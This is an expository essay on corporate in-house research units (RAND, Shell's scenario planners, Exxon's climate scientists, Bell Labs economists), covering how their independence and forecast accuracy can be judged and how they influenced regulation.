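# In-house futures and policy research units at technology companies, and their influence

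## What these units are and how they can be judged

Some companies employ teams, called in-house units, to study the future or the effects of the company's own products on the public, and publish part of the findings. Oil companies, a telephone monopoly, a ride-hailing firm and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have all done so. These units differ from lobbying offices, which try to win particular decisions, and from product research, which tries to make something the company can sell. Their staff often know more about their industry than anyone outside it, but their employer has a stake in their conclusions.

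### Four forms

A corporate scenario team is a small group, usually close to the planning department, that writes detailed accounts of possible futures, called scenarios, usually without probabilities. The best known is Shell's. Its scenarios give the company warning, because managers who have already worked through a collapse in the oil price on paper have had time to think about what they would do.

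An industrial research laboratory is much larger than a futures or policy unit. Its scientists and engineers work on problems beyond the next product and produce inventions for the company. Most of these staff have little to do with public policy, but a few laboratories have also employed people whose findings were directly relevant to it, such as the economists at AT&T's Bell Laboratories and the climate scientists at Exxon.

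A company-funded institute sits outside the company, often at a university or think tank, but depends on the company's money. The company pays for this distance because a finding carries more weight in a hearing under a university's name than under the company's own. This benefit is usually called legitimacy.

The newest form is the strategy or policy research team at a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. These teams study how AI may affect jobs, security or government, and some of their papers propose new rules. They give the company arguments to take to regulators, sometimes with data on its own models that outsiders don't have. The benefits overlap in practice, because an AI developer's team may write scenarios, and a scenario team's published work can earn its company a good deal of legitimacy.

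### How RAND left Douglas Aircraft

The American military faced this conflict of interest just after the Second World War. In 1946 the Army Air Forces gave the Douglas Aircraft Company a contract to keep the civilian scientists who had helped win the war. The group was called Project RAND, short for "research and development". According to RAND's *Our History*, its first assignment was to design a satellite in three weeks. Its standing task was to recommend "preferred" methods and equipment for air warfare. People on Douglas's payroll were therefore advising Douglas's customer, under an advisory council of aircraft company executives.

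In a talk around 1955, a RAND speaker called the Douglas contract "a matter of expediency" and said it ended because, after two years, the group was big enough to stand alone. In recollections that Digby (2001) collected in *Early RAND*, Arthur Raymond, who had been chief engineer at Douglas, said more bluntly that it had become clear such an organisation had to be independent of Douglas. RAND dates the separation to 14 May 1948, when the project became a nonprofit corporation with its own trustees. The new corporation needed capital, and the Ford Foundation lent it $1 million interest-free and guaranteed a bank loan, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *RAND Corporation*.

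This ended RAND's tie to the manufacturer but not to its customer, the Air Force. Ed Barlow, who joined RAND in December 1948, recalled in Digby's collection that Frank Collbohm, RAND's head until 1967, refused to let the Air Force dictate topics or answers. Barlow also recalled telling Collbohm in 1960 that he would like to work on something other than Air Force problems. Collbohm replied that Barlow was free to, but that there would be no money to pay him.

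Still, RAND staff did contradict their client on large questions. In 1951 the Air Force asked for help in choosing overseas bomber bases and expected a plan suited to striking first. The RAND team recommended placing the bombers where they could survive a Soviet attack and retaliate, a recommendation many officers disliked. The analyst Carl Builder tells the story in RAND's *Project AIR FORCE 1946-1996* (1996), an anniversary volume and so favorable to RAND. But Builder also admits that RAND's managers could be nervous about challenging clients.

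The Air Force met the same conflict in its missile programme. From 1954 it had a private firm, Ramo-Wooldridge, set specifications and direct the other contractors. The firm's largest stockholder, Thompson Products, hoped to use it to enter new fields of production, so the Air Force barred Ramo-Wooldridge from making hardware. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Nonprofits’* (1961), the ban did not reassure the other contractors, who disliked opening their technical data to a likely competitor. In 1959 a House committee concluded that the part of the business doing this work had no future with the Air Force unless it became a nonprofit. The Air Force responded by creating the nonprofit Aerospace Corporation.

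Few technology companies have made such a unit independent, as Douglas did. Most keep it on the payroll and rely on internal rules, so judging the unit depends on those rules.

### Six tests

The same six questions apply to every company, AI developers included.

1. Who pays? A unit with one funder can lose everything over one finding. RAND had this problem even after 1948, and a corporate unit nearly always has it.
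2. Who can dismiss the head? Someone who serves at the chief executive's pleasure has less room than someone who answers to independent trustees.
3. Who approves publication? Publication review is a company's procedure for approving, changing or blocking its employees' research before release. It matters whether the reviewers are researchers or lawyers, and whether outsiders can learn what they stopped.
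4. Whose view does the publication express: the author's, the unit's or the company's?
5. Can an outsider check the forecasts?
6. By what route does the work reach a regulator? It may arrive as a formal filing, as testimony, as a paper that officials cite, or with an employee who moves into government.

The last question concerns the kind of influence a unit has. Agenda-setting is influence over which questions and options policymakers consider, not which option they choose, and research is well suited to it. Regulatory capture is the stronger charge that regulation has come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Evidence of agenda-setting is not by itself evidence of capture. A bad answer to any of the six questions doesn't show that a given finding is wrong, but it is a good reason to look for an outside check.

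### Scoring forecasts

Whether an outsider can check a forecast depends mostly on how it is written. A point forecast states that a given thing will happen, or reach a given value, by a given date. RAND made one in June 1957, when it warned the Air Force that the Soviet Union would orbit its first satellite around 17 September, according to Time's *Top Hand at Rand*. Sputnik went up on 4 October, 17 days later. The forecast was close, but one remembered success is weak evidence of skill, because people retell the successes. A fair test would include all of a forecaster's predictions, and Builder concedes that some RAND ideas "misjudged the unfolding future".

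If the forecaster also states a probability, a finer measure is available. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed it, and it now carries his name. For an event that either happens or does not, the Brier score in its usual modern form is

(f − o)²

where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose an analyst gives a probability of 0.8 that a bill will pass this year. If it passes, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it fails, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. An analyst who answers 0.5 to everything scores 0.25 every time. The original formula in Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, adds the squared errors for both outcomes, "happens" and "does not happen", so it runs from 0 to 2 and the successful 0.8 forecast scores 0.08. It is worth checking which version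 an author has used.

Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by hedging or bluffing. An analyst who believes an event has a probability of 0.8 but reports q expects a score of 0.8(q − 1)² + 0.2q², where lower is better. This is lowest, at 0.16, when q is 0.8, so the analyst does best by reporting the probability they believe. Reporting certainty raises the expected score to 0.20, and reporting 0.5 raises it to 0.25.

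A forecaster's score means little until it is compared with a simple baseline. In Brier's worked example, a forecaster gave ten probabilities of rain, and it rained three times. The forecasts averaged 0.19 on the original scale, better than the 0.42 for someone who said 0.3 every time. Brier also sorted 85 forecasts by their stated probability and counted how often rain followed, a check now known as calibration. Rain followed only about half of the forecasts of 80 percent or more, so the forecaster was overconfident.

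A scenario without probabilities can't be scored this way, because there is no f. Suppose a planning team describes one future with a heavy carbon tax and another without, and the tax then takes effect. A reader who takes the first scenario to have meant 0.9 will score it 0.01, while one who takes it to have meant 0.1 will score it 0.81. The text supports neither reading, and both readers already know what happened when they interpret it. Detailed scenarios are even harder to score, because they include many events and somebody has to decide which ones count.

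Forecasts made in words can still be compared with events. The World Meteorological Organization's Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research lists checks for them, such as comparison by eye or by category, but reserves its probabilistic methods for forecasts that include numbers. Defenders of scenarios may object to scoring because scenarios are meant to prepare managers for several futures, not to pick one. That seems fair, but the test then becomes whether the managers made better decisions, which is much harder to establish.

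### The disclaimer

A disclaimer states that a publication gives its authors' views and not those of their employer. AI developers, including OpenAI, use disclaimers, but economists have studied them most closely, though indirectly, at central banks. The Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, applies one to the roughly 28,000 publications in its *Central Bank research hub*, and the People's Bank of China has a similar one for its working papers. Disclaimers let economists publish results that their bank has not adopted, and they keep readers from treating every staff paper as a hint about interest rates.

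A reader may still wonder whether the employer's interests shaped the result. *Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) examined this question in research on quantitative easing (QE), the large-scale purchase of bonds by a central bank to stimulate the economy. Central bank economists who estimate how well QE worked are evaluating their own employer's policy, while academics are not. Fabo and colleagues searched for every study released before July 2018 that estimated QE's effect on output or prices in the United States, the United Kingdom or the euro area, and found 54 studies by 116 authors. Two teams of two economists coded the studies separately and then resolved their disagreements.

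| | At least one central bank author | No central bank author |
|---|---|---|
| Average peak effect on output | 1.75% | 1.00% |
| Average peak effect on the price level | 1.79% | 0.54% |
| Share finding a statistically significant effect on output | 100% | 50% |
| Share finding a statistically significant effect on prices | 89% | 75% |

The central bank papers also used more favourable adjectives in their abstracts. The gap stayed much the same when Fabo and colleagues looked only at published papers, and it remained when they controlled for the type of economic model.

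They then looked for a mechanism, with less certain results. Central bank authors who reported larger effects on output did better in their next career move. An estimate one standard deviation higher went with a gain of about half a rank, or half the step from Economist to Senior Economist. This result is based on 33 cases and lost significance once they added authors with no recorded job change. They also surveyed 54 heads of research, of whom 24 answered. In two thirds of those banks, the head of research always approves papers before release, and in a third, the bank's board does so at least sometimes. A twenty-fifth respondent withdrew after the first version of the paper circulated. For comparison, they looked at the Bundesbank, whose leaders publicly opposed QE. Its researchers reported peak effects on output 0.88 percentage points below the academics', though only two Bundesbank papers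 covered output.

The paper does not establish that the central bankers were wrong. Fabo and colleagues say that economists who believe in policy intervention may choose to work at central banks, and that the academics could be the biased ones. In 2020 they subtitled the first version "Conflicts of Interest in Economic Research"; the later subtitle refers only to comparing findings.

The statistics are also disputed. Weale and Wieladek (2023), in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*, reran the main regressions with methods that give less weight to extreme estimates. Both had worked at the Bank of England and had papers in the sample. For the peak effect on output, standardised for the size of the programme, the gap between central bank and academic estimates fell from 0.164 percentage points to 0.062 with one method and 0.018 with another, and neither of the lower figures was statistically significant.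 They found that the results on tone and careers held up. Fabo and colleagues (2023) replied in a policy brief that the gap was positive across the whole distribution of estimates, though mostly not significant, and widest among the largest estimates. They saw no reason to discount the extreme papers, several of which had been influential. The results probably mean that a typical central bank paper differs little from a typical academic one, and that the very favourable estimates come disproportionately from central banks.

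Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Federal Reserve, relied on one of the extreme papers in a 2012 speech when he credited bond purchases with "significant help for the economy". In 2015 the Financial Times reported that QE seemed to have worked, and identified one researcher as a member of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee and another as president of the San Francisco Federal Reserve. A paper can carry the employer's authority when somebody quotes it, even if its cover says the views are personal.

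Working for a central bank does not tilt results on every subject either. In *Optimal Inflation Rate* (2026), a meta-analysis of 777 estimates from 116 studies, central bank and university authors' estimates of the best inflation rate differed by 0.028 percentage points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The comparison is rough because it pools very different models, but it suggests that outsiders have to measure an employer's effect question by question rather than infer it from the affiliation.

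Every central bank economist in the QE sample may have sincerely held the views in their paper, in which case the disclaimers were accurate. Hiring, promotion and approval for release can all shape a body of research even when everyone believes what they write. Central banks also release some unwelcome research, such as Fabo and colleagues' own paper, which appeared in the European Central Bank's working paper series with the usual disclaimer on the cover. They could measure the gap only because academics had studied the same policy using public data. When only the company has the data, there may be no outside estimates to compare with its own.

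## Shell and Exxon: scenarios of oil and projections of warming

Oil companies have to think decades ahead because a new field or refinery takes years to build and longer to pay for itself. Shell's planners wrote scenarios about the oil market, and Exxon's scientists calculated how much fossil fuels would warm the planet. Both companies left enough documents for outsiders to judge the results.

### From Herman Kahn to Shell

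Companies adopted scenarios from military planning. Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, became notorious for arguing that a country could survive a nuclear war, and he made officials think through such a war by describing how it might unfold. In 1961 he left to found the Hudson Institute, a think tank that sold RAND's methods to companies. Companies were receptive by the end of the decade because, as Fosbrook (2017) recounts in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, many corporate planners had come to distrust forecasts that only extended recent trends and so gave no warning of political or social upheaval.

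Shell was an early client of Kahn's. In 1965 it introduced the Unified Planning Machinery, a computerised system that planned the whole business six years ahead and assumed steady growth. That year it also told Ted Newland, a veteran manager, to think about the future, and put him in what he remembered as a little cubicle on the 18th floor. Wilkinson and Kupers (2013) tell this story in *Living in the Futures*. Both had worked at Shell, and they interviewed almost every surviving member of the scenario team.

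In 1967 Newland and Pierre Wack, a planner at Shell's French company, took part in a Hudson Institute exercise on the year 2000. *Ghost in a Shell* (Andersson, 2021), a history based on the scenario archive at Oxford, describes the two worlds that Shell drew from the exercise. In the "Belle Epoque", growth continued and multinational companies dominated world trade. In the "World of Internal Contradictions", exporting countries restricted supply, Western governments intervened, and the big oil companies declined as the big coal companies had before them.

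Kahn's American school tended to attach probabilities to its futures, while a French school asked which future people ought to want. According to Wilkinson and Kupers, Newland and Wack avoided both approaches and required only that a scenario be plausible. This kept managers from simply planning for the most likely case, but it also means that nobody can give Shell's scenarios a Brier score, which measures the accuracy of probabilistic forecasts.

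### Wack's method

Wack moved to the London planning department in 1971. His 1985 Harvard Business Review article, *Scenarios*, describes how the scenario method developed, including the attempts that failed.

His trial run in France combined two uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful, and whether the government would open its protected oil market. The four resulting scenarios contained no useful advice for managers, who already knew that gas might be plentiful or scarce. The first set for Shell's top management, in 1971, had the same weakness. It contained a "surprise-free" future, one in which exporting governments tripled their tax on oil, one with half the economic growth, and one in which coal and nuclear power took market share from oil. The managers were used to risk from deciding where to drill, but for those decisions geologists gave them theories and comparisons to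 reason with, while the scenarios only listed uncertainties.

Wack responded by first separating what was already determined from what was still uncertain. He illustrated this with a monsoon. If heavy rain falls on the upper Ganges, a flood will reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days later and Benares two days after that. Anyone who knows about the rain can predict the flood.

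Shell's planners took the exporting countries one by one and asked how much oil each had and how much money it could usefully spend. Saudi Arabia had enormous reserves but could not have spent the income from pumping at full speed. Indonesia had a large population in need of money but far less oil. No exporter had both ample reserves and ample uses for the revenue, so none had a good reason to produce as much as the forecasts required. Meanwhile, demand was climbing steeply, by about 20 percent a year in Japan. Wack, one of the planners, concluded that power would pass from the buyers of oil to the sellers whatever else happened. He was uncertain when the shift would come, how much prices would rise and how Western governments would react.

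The planners then built a small number of internally consistent futures around that fixed point. In September 1972 they presented two families of scenarios to Shell's top management. The A family assumed that oil supply would be disrupted around 1975, when the companies' price agreement with the exporters was due for renegotiation. In its three versions, private companies solved the problem, governments took over, or nobody solved it and an energy crisis followed.

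Shell's planners used the B family of scenarios for their last step, which was to confront managers with their own assumptions. Most managers expected to go on drilling, building refineries and expanding sales, so the planners described what the world would have to look like for that to work. They called one version the "three miracles".

The first miracle was geological. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of finding the necessary reserves at 30 percent in each oil province. If there were four provinces with independent prospects, the chance of success in all of them would be 0.3⁴, or about 0.8 percent. The second miracle was political, because the exporters would have to drain their only valuable resource for the convenience of their customers and leave the proceeds in banks while inflation reduced their value. The third was luck in avoiding any war, accident or unexpected surge in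 demand, because there would be no spare capacity anywhere.

Wack thought this demolition won the directors' attention. Drawing on Wack's papers and British government archives, Turnbull (2022) reports in *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'* that Wack and Newland settled on a plan during a retreat at a French monastery. They would frustrate senior executives for four or five days, until the tension made them receptive.

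In 1973 the planners made the disruption their base case. They compared Shell to a canoeist who hears white water around the bend, and called the period ahead "the Rapids". They kept two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late, to measure how much Shell would regret preparing too early.

### Before and after October 1973

After the September 1972 presentation, Shell's management extended scenario planning to the central offices and larger operating companies and agreed to warn the governments of oil-importing countries. Over the following months, though, Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on what they had heard.

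The investment most clearly linked to the planners' pre-crisis work turned out badly. They had described a future with much more coal and nuclear power, and in 1973 Shell bought half of General Atomic, Gulf Oil's nuclear subsidiary, which had a gas-cooled reactor design. Shell later concluded that nobody could build the reactor at a profit, and Gulf bought back the stake in 1981. Jefferson (2022) calls the purchase costly in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*. He became Shell's chief economist in January 1974 and worked on the scenario team for five years.

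In October 1973 war broke out between Israel and its neighbours. Arab exporters cut supplies, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled. Shell's planners had foreseen the direction of the change but not its size or date. According to Jefferson, a Shell study of January 1971 included no price above $2.75 a barrel by 1975. The highest price in the scenario book of January 1973, under the heading "Energy Crisis", was $6.15. By January 1974 the exporters' posted price was $11.65. Jefferson writes that he had privately told Shell's chairman to expect $10 to $12, but the evidence for this is his own memory.

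The crisis persuaded the managers whom the presentations had not persuaded. Shell gave its national companies more freedom because the planners expected the shock to hit each country differently. From 1974 the planners interviewed managers across the group to turn their attention to new opportunities, especially exploration outside the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC). In Jefferson's experience, the scenario team affected investment mainly by restraining it. In 1975 he persuaded the chemicals planners that a rise in orders came from customers restocking and did not signal a general recovery.

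### The story of seventh to second

Popular accounts claim far more. Mind Tools, a management-training website, says the planners' preparations helped Shell rise from seventh to second most profitable oil company in a year. A strategy+business profile of Wack credits scenarios with warning Shell's directors of the 1973 crisis, the 1979 price shock, the 1986 oil market collapse and the fall of the Soviet Union.

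Wack's article contains no such ranking, and the jump is hard to believe given his estimate that a new oil facility typically took five years to bring into service. Managers who heard the warning in late 1972 and 1973, and mostly did not act on it, could hardly have transformed the company's profits within a year. Profits also rose across the industry, since every company holding oil gained from the higher price. Rivals such as BP and Gulf depended more on Middle Eastern concessions, so nationalisation probably hurt them more, regardless of what their planners had told them.

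Wilkinson and Kupers have reason to be proud of Shell's scenario method, but they write that they have "no solid examples" of Shell anticipating developments better than other companies, and they refer to the "mythology" around the 1970s crises. They think that scenarios about a particular project or country led to better decisions, but that the global ones helped only indirectly. Other companies had also seen the risk that OPEC would restrict supply. BP had studied it and warned the British government.

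Sources disagree about the date of the Rapids scenarios. Wack put them in 1973, before the embargo, while Andersson says the planners started on them in 1971. Jefferson says that his colleague Gareth Price thought of the term, and that it first appeared in a scenario book of October 1974, a year after the price rise. The river diagram that Turnbull reproduces comes from the same book. However, Wilkinson and Kupers record two extra scenarios about an energy shortage some nine months after those of January 1973. Wack's team had probably worked out the main argument before the embargo, but the name and diagram may have come later.

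Jefferson's larger complaint is that one gifted presenter received credit for a team's work, and he quotes Jimmy Davidson, the former head of planning, making the same point. Turnbull reports Fosbrook's related argument that Wack's reputation owed much to later self-promotion and to two admirers who sold management books. But Turnbull also concludes from Wack's papers that the forecasts influenced the company. Andersson notes that Shell paid the economic historians who wrote its official history, and that their work helped turn the scenarios into a global brand.

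Less famous decisions make a better case for the method. In November 1979 Jefferson, by then at Shell's European office, issued a "Hard Times" scenario in which the oil price rose sharply, fell and then partly recovered. In 1981 he used it to talk Shell's refining planners out of an expansion. The price collapsed at the end of 1985 and began to recover in late 1986. The dated scenario led to a decision that events supported, but this is only one case, and Jefferson chose it himself. Cornelius (2005), then the group's chief economist, says in *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* that scenarios also help a company identify investments it could make later and judge when to commit.

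### What the planners missed

The January 1976 scenario book projected that nuclear power would approach half of electricity generation by 1990, though it included a "nuclear disappointment" case. Nuclear plants supplied about a sixth of the world's electricity in 1990. Jefferson writes that in March 1976 he became convinced that the opposition would eventually overthrow the Shah of Iran, but only one colleague on the team agreed. In June 1978 the planners did mention a possible coup in Saudi Arabia or Iran, as a political "accident". The Shah fell early in 1979 and oil prices rose steeply again. Jefferson accuses Wack and Newland of incurable optimism and says that they prepared too late for the price collapse that followed.

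For its 2007 long-term energy scenarios, published in 2008, Shell's team built a detailed model of the world energy system, but this did not solve the problem. Wilkinson and Kupers concede that within a few years three large events had departed from the model: the 2008 financial crisis, the boom in American shale gas and Germany's faster move to renewables after the Fukushima nuclear accident. The model was still useful, because the team had already traced the effect of a deep recession and gave Shell's executives recession scenarios within days of the collapse of Lehman Brothers. The planners also failed to foresee the Covid-19 pandemic, according to the E&E News headline *An oil giant predicted future warming — but missed the virus*.

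There were also successes, but it is hard to know how much credit they deserve. In 1998 Shell's planners published one scenario, "The New Game", in which the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gas emissions worked. In the other, "People Power", the European Union ratified the treaty and the United States did not. "People Power" was right about ratification, but the planners gave no probabilities, so the pair deserves no more credit as a forecast than a coin toss between the two outcomes. In a video on Shell's website, the scholar Philip Bobbitt gives the usual defence, that scenarios are really about how people decide now.

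### Scenarios for governments

Shell's scenarios reached governments almost as early as they reached its managers. In October 1971 Shell's chairman, David Barran, warned the British prime minister, Edward Heath, of a coming world energy crisis. Barran had an ally in Victor Rothschild, who had recently retired as Shell's research director. Rothschild ran Heath's policy unit, the Central Policy Review Staff, and employed people on loan from Shell.

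In May 1973 Rothschild's unit produced an energy report with three scenarios of its own, "Easy", "Scarce" and "Crisis", in which oil reached $3.75, $6 and $9 a barrel. The Department of Trade and Industry still expected prices to fall. On this question, the advisers with Shell connections informed the government better than its own department did.

The advice also served Shell. Turnbull argues that the company feared nationalisation and heavy regulation, by importing countries as well as exporters. Its planners therefore recommended that consumers use less oil, which was odd advice from an oil company. Saving energy would weaken OPEC's hold, and if higher prices produced the savings, governments would have less reason to intervene. Ian Read, a Shell employee on loan to Rothschild's unit, wrote the government's study of energy conservation. Shell helped set the agenda at this stage, but its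 influence had limits. Heath shelved an early briefing by Rothschild, a Treasury economist attacked the pricing proposals, and Read conceded in his own first draft that conservation could not solve the immediate crisis. According to Turnbull, the idea of saving energy through market prices nevertheless outlasted Heath and later became one justification for privatising Britain's energy industries.

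Other governments wanted to hear the scenarios. When Jefferson and a colleague visited the US Federal Energy Agency in March 1975, officials gathered an audience of nearly 250 people in about four hours. Wilkinson and Kupers describe scenarios as a way into "privileged conversations" with governments and owners of oil and gas. Members of the team worked on scenarios with the Chinese government, and Shell wrote others for state oil companies in Brunei, Kuwait, Nigeria and Oman. Shell's anniversary book (2013) has chapters on scenario planning in Singapore and on the United Nations' scenarios for AIDS in Africa.

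Since 1992 Shell has also published shortened versions of its global scenarios, after keeping the full ones to itself long enough to benefit from them. Unlike a staff economist's paper, these are company publications. According to Wilkinson and Kupers, Shell's leaders have rarely refused to share a scenario but have sometimes asked for rewrites, and the scenario operation has come close to being shut down at least three times.

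Andersson finds the same message throughout the scenarios she studied, which run to the mid-1990s: a prosperous, market-based future with multinational companies as its guardians is set against a declining world of state control. The 1989 pair fits this less neatly, since its greener future, "Sustainable World", involves limited growth for the energy business. In the "Mountains" scenario from the 2013 set, strong governments bring emissions down, partly by unlocking plentiful natural gas. Shell sells natural gas and so has a commercial interest in that future, though the scenario can still be informative.

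Andersson found almost nothing from before the late 1980s in the scenario archive about how burning fossil fuels affects the climate. But Shell knew about these effects. Its staff completed an internal study, *The Greenhouse Effect*, in November 1985 and circulated it more widely in May 1988. Exxon's scientists had by then been projecting global warming for about a decade.

### How accurate Exxon's scientists were

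In July 1977 James Black, an Exxon scientist, briefed the company's Management Committee on carbon dioxide and warming. Exxon then began its own research programme, usually in collaboration with academics. One projection came from forecasting work in the Corporate Planning Department in 1981. The following year Exxon circulated it widely among its managers in a briefing marked as proprietary.

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Science, January 2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes checked these forecasts against the temperature record. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed publications by company scientists, and found 12, dating from 1977 to 2003, that projected temperature and gave the greenhouse gas levels behind the projection. These seven internal memos and five scientific papers contained 16 projections. Exxon's scientists had produced 12 of them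 with models they built or ran themselves, and had taken the other four from outside research.

A scientist may understand the climate well and still guess future emissions badly, so Supran and colleagues made two comparisons for each projection. The simpler one set the projected warming per decade beside the observed warming, from the year of publication to 2019 or the last year projected. The other allowed for errors about emissions. It used radiative forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap, in watts per square metre:

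ΔF = 5.35 × ln(C₁ / C₀)

Here C₀ and C₁ are the concentrations of carbon dioxide at the start and end. Doubling the concentration gives a forcing of about 3.7. The warming implied by a doubling is then

3.7 × ΔT / ΔF

where ΔT is the change in temperature. Suppose a model shows 0.6°C of warming while carbon dioxide rises from 340 to 410 parts per million. The forcing is about 1.0, so the model implies roughly 2.2°C for a doubling, a figure that can be compared with the same calculation for the real world. Supran and colleagues fitted trend lines through all the years instead of using only the end points, but the idea is the same.

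They called a projection consistent with observations if the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero. They also gave each one a skill score, which compares its error with the error of someone who predicted no change at all:

skill = 1 − (error of the projection / error of predicting no change)

If the world warms by 0.20°C per decade and a model projected 0.25°C, its skill is 1 − 0.05/0.20, or 75 percent. A perfect projection scores 100 percent, and one that does worse than predicting no change scores below zero.

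| | Warming over time | Warming relative to forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent, counting all 16 projections | 10 (63%) | 12 (75%) |
| Consistent, counting 12 separate graphs and tables | 10 (83%) | 9 (75%) |
| Average skill, all 16 projections | 67% | 67% |
| Average skill, models built or run by Exxon scientists | 72% | 75% |
| Average skill, 18 academic and government projections | 69% | 69% |
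| James Hansen's 1988 projections | 38–66% | 28–81% |

Hansen, a NASA scientist, presented his projections to the US Congress. Exxon's scientists projected an average of 0.20°C of warming per decade, and the 18 outside projections averaged 0.19°C. A 1985 paper by the academic Martin Hoffert and Exxon's Brian Flannery had the best result, with its central projection scoring 99 percent for warming over time. Black's 1977 projection had the worst, overestimating the warming and scoring below zero on both measures.

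The skill scores are stronger evidence than the counts of consistent projections, because wide error bars make a consistency test easier to pass, and some of the projections that failed had no error bars at all. The planning department's 1982 projection narrowly failed the test on warming over time but had a skill score of 82 percent. The scores show that Exxon's scientists did about as well as other competent climate modellers, which is what Supran and colleagues wanted to establish, but not that they had special foresight.

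Company scientists made other predictions that held up well. In 11 documents from 1979 to 1985, they estimated when warming would become detectable against natural variation, and the median estimate was 2000, give or take five years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, announced detection in 1995. The company scientists also judged correctly that warming would overwhelm any natural drift towards an ice age. They were less precise about how much carbon humanity could emit from 2015 to 2100 while keeping warming below 2°C, with estimates ranging from 251 to 716 billion tonnes, compared with a modern range of 442 to 651 billion.

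Two of the three researchers, Supran and Oreskes, are not neutral. They disclose that they have given expert input to some of the lawsuits against ExxonMobil and supported campaigns for investors to sell fossil fuel shares. The work by Supran and colleagues received funding from the Rockefeller Family Fund and Harvard. But most of the evidence does not depend on trusting them, because the company itself had put some of the internal documents online, the scientific papers were public, and the scoring method came from earlier tests of academic models. Other internal projections may exist that nobody has released, but ExxonMobil would have had good reason to publish any that contradicted the rest.

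### What Exxon said in public

In 1988 an internal Exxon memo set out a public affairs strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty" in climate science. After Exxon merged with Mobil in 1999, ExxonMobil's chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that projections rested on "completely unproven climate models" or on speculation. In 2000 he wrote that scientists did not yet understand the climate well enough to make reasonable predictions, although the company's own scientists had been making them for some twenty years.

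His successor, Rex Tillerson, called the models "not competent" in 2013. Two years later he said that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450. Exxon's 1982 projection had put the difference at 1.3°C of extra warming. In a 2001 press release, the company said that people in the 1970s had worried about global cooling, although Black had told Exxon's leaders in 1977 to expect warming.

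These statements were directly relevant to regulation because uncertainty was the main argument for delaying it. Exxon belonged to the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that campaigned against the Kyoto Protocol, and ExxonMobil funded the Cato Institute, a think tank that published doubts about the science. InfluenceMap, a firm that tracks corporate lobbying, has more recently judged that ExxonMobil's lobbying as a whole opposes the goals of the 2015 Paris Agreement. The effect of the company's campaign is harder to judge, because many other firms and politicians opposed climate rules and nobody can observe what American policy would have been without Exxon.

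ExxonMobil rejects the accusation. When the Science paper appeared, company spokesman Todd Spitler said that those who talk about what "Exxon Knew" are wrong in their conclusions. The company says critics have presented ordinary internal debate as a disinformation campaign. It has also cited a December 2019 judgment in New York, where the state failed to prove that ExxonMobil had misled investors about how it accounted for the cost of future climate rules. That judgment addressed a different question, and the judge wrote that it was a securities case, not a climate case.

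Exxon has a stronger defense in its published record. The company let its scientists publish in journals, and five of the twelve documents that Supran and colleagues scored were publicly available. This is hard to reconcile with a simple story of concealment, but it doesn't explain why Exxon's chief executives dismissed the kind of model that its own staff were publishing.

### Accuracy and influence

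Wack presented to Shell's directors and Black to Exxon's Management Committee. Shell's directors then took the planners' warning to governments themselves, so what the company told Heath broadly matched what its planners believed. Exxon's executives received better forecasts, at least by any measure available to outsiders, but said something different in public.

Exxon's scientists stated how much warming they expected, over what period and under what assumptions, so outsiders could check their projections decades later. The evidence that Shell's scenarios were valuable consists mainly of managers' recollections, some of them from people competing for credit. A company that publishes scenarios now, as Anthropic does about the economy, faces the same choice between provoking thought and making projections that others can check.

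Exxon's scientists could publish, under their own names, results that were bad for the business, so publication review was not the main obstacle to their influence. They had no say over the company's advertisements, its executives' speeches or its lobbying, and no rule required any of these to agree with the research. Few outsiders compared the research with the company's public statements until journalists published the internal memos in 2015, 38 years after Black's briefing.

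## AT&T: economists at Bell Labs and the regulation of a monopoly

AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, employed economists at Bell Telephone Laboratories (Bell Labs) who studied how governments regulate monopolies. AT&T ran the Bell System, which consisted of its long-distance network, the local companies that provided most of the country's telephone service, and Western Electric, which made the equipment. AT&T and Western Electric jointly owned Bell Labs.

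### How telephone bills paid for research

Regulators set telephone rates so that AT&T could cover its costs and earn a permitted return on its capital. Customers therefore paid for any research that regulators accepted as a cost, and they had no rival company to switch to. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision No. 90362* (1979) describes the license contract, an agreement under which each local company paid AT&T 1 percent of its adjusted revenue until October 1974 in return for advice and the results of AT&T's research.

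Bell Labs' income therefore did not depend on the success of any project. According to the National Research Council's *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006), the money was more than enough for almost six decades of open-ended research, which produced the transistor, the laser and information theory. Noll (2015), in *Memories*, puts the cost of research in the mid-1960s at about 0.3 percent of the Bell System's revenue, or three cents on a $10 telephone bill. Noll, an engineer at Bell Labs in those years, estimates that research took only about 12 percent of its budget. Most of the rest went to developing equipment, which Western Electric mainly paid for.

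Regulators found it hard to separate research from product development. Pacific Telephone's payment under the license contract rose from $12.2 million in 1965 to $59.3 million in 1976, and two accountants on the California commission's staff spent about two years finding out what the money paid for. They argued that part of it went to developing products that Western Electric sold in competition with other manufacturers, who had to recover such costs in their own prices. The commission agreed that telephone customers should not pay for this, but it could not stop the payments or change Western Electric's prices. It could only keep the cost out of California telephone rates.

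### The 1956 consent decree

In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing companies. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, lobbied for AT&T, and in 1954 AT&T proposed patent licensing as the main remedy. The consent decree of January 1956, a court-approved settlement, left the Bell System intact, but AT&T had to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge and stay out of every business except telecommunications.

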